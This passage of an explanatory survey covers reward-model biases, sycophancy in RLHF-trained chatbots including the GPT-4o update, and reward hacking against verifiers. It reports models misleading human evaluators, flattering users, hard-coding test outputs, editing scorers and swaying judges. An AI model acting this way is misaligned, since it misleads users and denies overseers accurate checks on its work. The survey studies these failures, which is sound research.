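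The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were all trained on this collection, yet their choices still differed from people's on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. In a sample of the training data, an answer with a list or similar structure beat one without it 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. On test pairs that isolated each feature, the features correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Training had apparently turned small imbalances in carefully prepared data into much stronger preferences in the reward model.

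*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) scaled up the curation to 26 million preference pairs out of 40 million. People checked some of the labels, and language models guided by their work judged the rest. On average, the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one. The 8-billion-parameter version ranked first among open models on all seven benchmarks tested, which measured resistance to style biases, among other things.

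However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test built from new human prompts, with scores that track later performance much better. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

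Part of that drop comes from the format. In the original test, a reward model picks the better of two answers. In most of RewardBench 2, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has to pick one good answer over three bad ones. A reward model that gets 90% of single comparisons right would get all three right only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. So the lower scores show that the old test was too easy, but they don't mean that reward models are 20 points worse at comparing two answers.

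Tests aimed at particular biases are more informative here. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and still found biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence. It also found new biases related to answer order and the styles of particular language models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of reward hacking, and found severe failures on some kinds.

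Raters may also lack a stable preference that careful labels could capture. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that ratings of identical content in one preference dataset spanned the entire scale. Raters may have no opinion about a routine greeting or a plain fact, and their scores may reflect the order of the answers or how they use the scale.

### When the raters are fooled

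Raters can share errors, just as reward models can, and adding raters then makes the label more consistent but less accurate. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of preferring a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one. A majority of three independent raters picks the wrong answer 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven picks it 75% of the time.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes human evaluators' mistakes more common. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check the evaluators' judgments.

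For the questions, 7-billion-parameter policies were trained on two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate people in a pilot study who checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced the output. Each cell below gives the figures before and after RLHF. The last column covers problems that both models got wrong.

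| Task and reward | Wrong human verdicts | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved of the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so they hadn't become lazier. When answering questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

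In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's code. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000, so it lacked the information to answer roughly 87% of the questions. The reward models never received the story, so they had no way to check which answers were correct and could reward only arguments that sounded plausible.

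Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer policy that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories, the newer policy learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model.

Wen's team replied that it left the information out deliberately, because real raters often can't read a long source. That fairly describes much rating work, but it doesn't explain why the policy should be unable to read the story. The policy and the reward model both lacked the information in the original experiment and both had it in the corrected one. Neither experiment on the stories tested the most important case, in which the policy can find the right answer but the judge can't check it.

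The programming result comes closer. Most of the policy's prompts were complete, though about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. The reward was still a much weaker check than a full set of tests, and people accepted more of the policy's wrong programs after training. Because this reward came from running tests, it resembles RLVR more than a learned preference score.

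The study shows that training can produce outputs that fool paid, experienced evaluators, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. Collecting more comparisons of those outputs under the same time limits would have added labels in favour of the wrong answers. Giving evaluators more time, the source text or better tests would be more useful than collecting more comparisons.

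### Scoring the data on the four tests

| | Symptom falls | Quality holds | Survives stronger optimisation | No other exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh comparisons | Yes, with most of the gain in three rounds | Yes, according to crowdworkers | Partly | Hardly tested |
| Swapped or rewritten answers | Yes for most targeted features | Mostly, with some loss on reasoning | Yes, up to best of 64 | Mixed |
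| More careful labels | Partly | Yes on benchmarks | Little evidence | No, several biases remain |

The artificial pairs have the best measured results, but most of those were obtained under light optimisation and with language models as judges. More careful labels improved reward models overall but did not remove the familiar biases.

Each new round of comparisons will include whatever exploit the policy has just found, even one that nobody has listed. The table doesn't capture this advantage, which makes repeated collection the most promising of these methods against unknown exploits, if raters can recognise them.

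## Was flattery harder to remove than length?

New comparisons remove an exploit only if raters mark it down, and people don't reliably mark down sycophancy. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It includes flattering users, dropping a correct answer because the user objects, and repeating a user's mistake without correcting it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found these habits in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%. The chatbots also gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to like it.

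### How much do people reward agreement?

Developers had used human feedback to train all five chatbots, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

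Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight people seem to give that feature. The regression predicted 71.3% of new preferences correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

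Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions to test whether agreement would be favored over truth. For each, they wrote a bare correction and had a model write both a correction with an explanation and a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

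These rates are for unusually convincing flattery, because the researchers picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 drafts. But the crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who does may be easier to please.

Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs advice they won't like. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded both how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claims were valid in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more, or less, than the answer it beat. The rest were ties. The last column gives the difference between these two rates for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid.

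| Dataset | Agreed more | Agreed less | Difference | Difference on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with bad moral claims, while the people who labelled Community Alignment, a five-country dataset designed to study differing values, slightly favoured pushback. So the bias depends a good deal on who the raters are and what they think the ratings are for.

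Preference training may not even be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training, on three benchmarks. After supervised training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. But the example answers may have come from chatbots that had already been trained on preferences, so preferences could still be an indirect cause.

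Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model they tested, and more so when the claim came from a professor. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every model after post-training. A fix that changes only the reward model would probably leave some of both kinds in place.

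### When does RLHF amplify sycophancy?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition for when optimisation makes it worse. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 if an answer agrees with it and 0 if not. With λ as the weight on the KL penalty and r as the reward, the ideal result of RLHF multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. It follows that:

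change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/λ)) / average of e^(r/λ)

Both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's own answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(r/λ) than correcting ones. Under light optimisation, the condition becomes simpler:

average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers > 0

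Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one. With a penalty of λ = 1, RLHF raises the rate to 29%. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.25, it raises the rate to 65%. If correcting answers get the higher reward instead, by the same 0.5, RLHF with the weaker penalty lowers the rate to 3%. Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers the reward favours.

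Average rewards can mislead under strong optimisation, because e^(r/λ) gives far more weight to the highest rewards. A few very persuasive answers that agree with the user can raise the rate of agreement even if answers that correct the user score higher on average.

The gap in rewards comes from the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices, the reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correcting one are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most pairs and still earn less reward on average. If raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60% to 40% in nine pairs but prefer the correcting answer by 99% to 1% in a tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

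The researchers also measured the gap in public reward models, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the correcting ones. When the researchers selected the best of n answers, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing agreement is λ·log(m₁/m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r/λ) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the example above, this penalty is 0.5, which exactly cancels the gap. The researchers proved that this penalty changes the RLHF policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The remedy also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy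 could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Synthetic data and internal probes

An earlier fix taught models directly that a user's opinion doesn't change the facts. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, turned public classification datasets into simple claims, for example that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented user agreed or disagreed with each claim, but the correct answer depended only on whether the claim was true.

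The researchers removed claims that the model couldn't judge without the user's opinion, since training on those would teach it to guess. They then fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models for 1,000 steps, which took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model.

After the fix, the models repeated the user's view on questions of opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often. Another test used absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, that the user endorsed. The larger models usually agreed with the user before the fix and rejected the sums almost every time after it. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and agreed with every wrong sum.

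The results on the sums suggest that the fix can carry over to new kinds of task. But Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, pointed out that the improvement on opinions was mostly on questions about language research and didn't extend to politics or philosophy.

Papadatos and Freedman changed the reward instead. They trained a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to recognise sycophantic answers from the activity inside the reward model. The probe's score S then became a penalty:

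corrected reward = R − c·S

They set c so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward. To test it, they asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems, with the user saying they liked the poem, saying they disliked it, or giving no opinion. They counted how often the feedback was warmer than it had been with no opinion, and measured how much more often this happened when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. As n rose to 32, selecting answers with the original reward widened this gap, while selecting them with the corrected reward narrowed it.

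The method needs access to the reward model's internals, and the researchers left its effect on general performance to later work. They also tested only one form of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) later compared three proposed forms. A classifier reading only the text told them apart with 57.8% accuracy, although they were perfectly separable in the model's internal activations. A probe trained on one form might therefore miss another that looks much the same to a reader.

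### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a change in rewards made ChatGPT much more sycophantic within one release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing the update to GPT-4o on 25 April, and that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trained its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shaped the result. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

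The company didn't publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total, weighted 80/20 | Total, weighted 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The primary reward scores honesty above flattery throughout. Once its weight falls below 60%, flattery gets the higher total reward, even though the primary reward itself hasn't changed. A fix that depends on outweighing another reward can fail whenever someone adds a new signal for an unrelated reason. Length control can fail in the same way, since a new reward that favoured long answers would undo the correction in ODIN's quality score.

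Thumbs ratings are a risky signal to add because they come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjectured that the bias towards agreement is strongest when that person also rates the answer, because raters favour what they already believe.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, a small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, so they failed to detect sycophancy for much the same reason as the new reward.

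On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce sycophancy. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, three days after completing the release, and finished about 24 hours later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

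### What fell afterwards

In training GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use and rewarded the less sycophantic ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

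These are large falls, and the results from real traffic make it unlikely that the model had only learned the test conversations. But OpenAI trained the model to lower a sycophancy score and then reported sycophancy scores without stating whether they came from a different grader. If the same grader was used for both, the model may have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that grader detects.

Anthropic also reported large improvements in a December 2025 post on protecting users' wellbeing. Its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on automated audits of sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions.

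Sycophancy was still common in some kinds of conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) studied 37,657 conversations from March and April of that year in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Anthropic used a classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly, and found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

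Anthropic then added training data on relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It reported that Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and that other areas improved too. The comparison used a stress test in which the models continued real conversations where earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. This is demanding because the model has to change course partway through, but the rate may not have halved in ordinary conversations.

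### What didn't fall

Results from independent tests are less favourable, although few of these tests follow one company's models over time. Yang and colleagues' open models are an exception because each stage of their training is public. The table shows their sycophancy after supervised training and in the final model.

| Benchmark | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up a correct answer when challenged | 53.4% → 42.6% | 60.5% → 67.9% | 50.9% → 45.7% |
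| Shared the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.7% | 79.6% → 93.5% | 84.8% → 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | 76.6% → 74.5% | 83.9% → 86.8% | 74.5% → 74.0% |

Two of the three models got better at defending correct answers, but social sycophancy hardly changed. Social sycophancy means validating users excessively, avoiding clear guidance and accepting the user's account of a situation without question. OLMo 3 also came to share users' opinions more often. Most of that increase came after preference training, in a stage that used verifiable rewards, when its score rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Replacing preference scores with verifiable rewards evidently doesn't guarantee less sycophancy in conversation.

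The social sycophancy scores came from ELEPHANT, a benchmark built largely from requests for advice and Reddit posts about personal conflicts. *PARROT* (2025) reports that in ELEPHANT's original tests, 11 models affirmed users far more than people did and often endorsed incompatible moral claims. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) summarises other research in which models affirmed users' actions 49–51% more often than humans did.

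Personal information about the user can make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversations revealing someone's personality and views also increased it, even when they came from someone other than the user. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore be more sycophantic than it appears in tests without memory.

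People also still like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews research in which participants even rated sycophantic models as less biased.

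So a developer who measures success by approval will tend to count the harm as an improvement. The GPT-4o release shows that this can happen at a company that already knew about the risk.

### Is flattery really different from length?

Flattery has probably been harder to remove than length, but some of the usual explanations hold up better than others.

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length, which a program can find by counting tokens. Measuring sycophancy requires a judge, and tests of it can disagree badly. SycEval, which mostly measures whether models give in on factual questions, ranked the same models in the opposite order from ELEPHANT. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one test and the least on the other. According to *SyPS* (2026), tests with neutral prompts may also underestimate sycophancy, because real users often express confidence, distress or a wish for validation.

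Still, sycophancy can be measured fairly well for a given definition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader agreed with the human majority on 92% of 299 examples. That is probably good enough to audit a model, but less reassuring for a reward, because training can favor answers the grader gets wrong. Sycophancy is easier to measure than padding in one respect, since researchers can change only the user's opinion and see whether the answer changes, without rewriting any answers.

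Sycophancy also depends on what the user believes, so the same answer can be honest with one person and sycophantic with another. A reward model can't detect sycophancy from the answer alone. Balancing a dataset between political views won't necessarily help, because raters can favour agreement on both sides.

Yet some sycophancy on factual questions looks like giving too much weight to claims in the prompt, rather than seeking the user's approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models followed a wrong claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Telling them that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference.

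Flattery differs from length most clearly in that people partly want it. They want some long answers too, but the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored padding more, and flattery less, than human voters did. Making a reward model match people more closely should lower the scores it gives to padding, but could raise the scores it gives to flattery.

The preference isn't universal, as the Community Alignment data shows, and some of it is reasonable. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes that whether socially sycophantic behaviour is warranted depends on context. Someone who has just lost a parent may need comfort more than a correction. This makes the target harder to set, because a developer has to decide when a user's approval is a poor guide to the user's interests.

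### Sycophancy on the four tests

The symptom fell by half to three-quarters or more on nearly every measure that a laboratory targeted, but social sycophancy in the open models fell little or not at all.

Quality held less well than it did with length control, because a model can avoid giving in to users by becoming stubborn. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four open models with DPO to keep correct answers under pressure. They then checked whether the models would still correct a wrong answer when given a reference note with good evidence. These are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

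| Questions | Gave up a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer given evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lesser-known people and things | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 |

The training made the model less likely to give in to pressure in 12 of the 16 pairings of four models with four datasets. In nine of those 12, the model also became less willing to accept evidence from either a reference note or the user. Training the model both to resist pressure and to accept evidence still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 pairings.

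The same pattern appears in stronger models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time, although only half of the suggestions were correct. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore looked less sycophantic but also ignored much more good advice.

The trade-off between resisting flattery and accepting valid corrections may not be inevitable. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27.4–46.7% of valid corrections, while those trained with the paper's own method, which rewards careful reasoning, accepted 64.8–79.6%. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that giving in and self-correction rise and fall together when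 a model's reply is cut short, but not when it has room to reason.

There is little direct evidence about stronger optimisation. The probe penalty worked under light optimisation, up to the best of 32 answers. In a much harder test, Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to be sycophantic and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. It picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. GPT-4o failed in a different way, as its safeguard stopped working when OpenAI changed the mix of rewards.

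Stubbornness is the best-documented exploit to replace flattery, and a developer who tracks only sycophancy would count it as progress. Flattery may also have become subtler. A grader that penalises obvious praise could teach a model to agree by leaving out an objection or accepting a doubtful premise. The falling sycophancy scores from OpenAI and Anthropic can't rule this out, because a grader that misses such answers would record them as improvements.

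## How do reasoning models exploit the programs that check their answers?

A verifier keeps human raters' tastes out of the reward, but it checks only part of what its designers want. A test suite runs a program on a limited set of inputs, and an answer checker looks at the final number and ignores the working. Reasoning models exploit the difference in four main ways:

- Hard-coded answers: the model stores the outputs that the visible tests expect instead of writing a program to compute them. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, describe a coding agent that was supposed to build a C compiler and produced a 2,900-line lookup table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.
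- Altered tests: the model edits the test file or interferes with the scoring program. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 changed how the scorer compared two values, so that they always matched.
- Leaked solutions: the model finds the answer instead of working it out. NIST, the US standards agency, lists cases in which models looked up benchmark answers online or found later bug fixes in a project's stored history.
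- Text that sways a judge: when the verifier is itself a language model, certain phrases make it accept wrong or empty answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites judges that approved an answer consisting only of a colon.

Weak tests also accept programs that contain no trick, only a bug that the tests miss.

The kind of error a verifier makes depends largely on what it checks. According to *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, rules for matching final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right, often in an unexpected format. Tests and judges more often accept wrong answers. An automated attacker found wrong fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software bugs.

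### How a false positive becomes a habit

GRPO compares each attempt at a task with the others in its group. Leaving aside the division by length, it weights each attempt's contribution to the update by the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task it can't solve. Fifteen fail, and one passes by hard-coding the expected outputs. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is 0.242. The cheat gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, which is about +3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. Training makes the cheat much more likely and the honest attempts slightly less likely, including any that were nearly right.

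| 16 attempts | Each cheat | Each honest pass | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cheat, 15 failures | +3.9 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 cheat, 14 honest passes, 1 failure | +0.26 | +0.26 | −3.9 |
| 8 cheats, 8 failures | +1 | – | −1 |
| 16 cheats | 0 | – | – |

On a task that most attempts solve honestly, training reinforces the same cheat only a fifteenth as strongly, and it reinforces each of the 14 honest solutions just as much as the cheat. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, changes the cheat's figures to 0.94 on the hard task and 0.06 on the easy one. The ratio is still 15 to 1, so training reinforces cheating most on tasks the model can't yet do.

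Cheating also reinforces itself, because the more often a model cheats, the more groups of attempts contain a cheat for training to reward. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being a cheat, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one. At 5%, about 56% do. Once the model cheats on every attempt, all the advantages are zero, and training on that task no longer pushes the model in any direction, including back towards honest work.

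Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when hacks gain on correct answers. They assumed a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Let G, H and N be the average directions in which the model's weights would have to move to make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely. In an idealised version of training, q grows exactly when

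(H − G)·(G − N) + q·|H − G|² > 0

The product (H − G)·(G − N) is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones, and negative if learning the task properly moves the model away from the hack. The other term is never negative and grows with q. If the product is −0.3 and |H − G|² is 1, hacks become less likely relative to correct answers while they make up less than 30% of accepted answers, and more likely above that. The directions change during training, so this threshold changes too.

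The researchers also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made the hack easy to find by demonstrating it in 30% of the model's earlier training examples, so the experiment doesn't indicate how often a hack will take over this completely.

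Their other main result is that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone. The prompts, answers and rewards would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Similarly, no one can detect an error that all members of an ensemble share from the ensemble's scores. Someone who recognises a lookup table in the code is using outside knowledge of what a correct program looks like.

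### Which verifier errors do harm?

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier and used it to train models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors and false negatives that followed a pattern mostly just slowed learning. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese.

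False positives did more damage when the model could learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* reports a set of runs in which the verifier accepted any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". Models that began with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly, while models rewarded for "python" wrote code and then made up the code's output.

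To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues averaged the advantages a perfect verifier would have given to answers that contained a trigger. When this average was negative, training collapsed if the trigger was already common, but a rare trigger tended to disappear before the model could exploit it.

The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted the results of training. When the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, accuracy leveled off too early. When it accepted them on only one side, it let through fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, probably because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

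*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic faults in a setting where a program could compute every answer's true score. A set of rules decided whether an AI agent could use a tool, based on ten features of the request, such as the user's role. Because the features had only 124,416 possible combinations, the program could work out exactly which features settled each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain the decisions by naming those features, and lost points for leaving any out or adding irrelevant ones.

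The researchers trained the model for 150 steps using either the exact score or one of seven kinds of faulty verifier. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two scores for one verifier, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | One rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | Scores slightly too low on average | 0.865 |
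| Coarse categories | Can't tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% noise | Randomly misreads which features the model named | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | Same, more often | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | Same, more often still | 0.641 |
| Decision only | Ignores the explanation | 0.714 |
| Recall only | No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Only asks whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

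The model hacked the recall and sufficiency verifiers by padding its explanations with extra features. In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of features it named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. If three features settle a decision and the model names them plus five others, the sufficiency verifier gives full marks, while the exact score is about 0.55. This is much like the padding that length bias encouraged in chatbots, although these explanations didn't use more words.

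The decision-only verifier failed in a different way. The model already got nearly all the decisions right, so in 137 of the 150 steps its attempts all received the same reward and it learned nothing.

The outdated rules did little harm because they still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. A verifier that scores every answer 0.3 too low, for example, produces the same advantages as a correct one. The judge's rankings were also fairly accurate, but one successful run with one judge is weak evidence that judges are safe.

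When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, the sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten runs, and clearly in seven. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Both of these studies added the errors deliberately. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined errors that occur naturally in a widely used set of Python tasks, and registered the main predictions before collecting the data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, with rewards from either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate set (about 105 per task), and did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests.

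Models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training because those tests accepted more wrong programs. But on new tasks, scored with the larger set of tests, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, and the analysis ruled out a gap of 1.5 points or more, the threshold set in advance. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong didn't grow during training.

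Nearly half of the false positives (47.6%) were programs with real bugs. The rest had other causes, such as mistakes in the larger test set. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and on the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 buggy programs were different. The weak tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the model was already making, without teaching it a trick. The finding covers only short runs of small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters).

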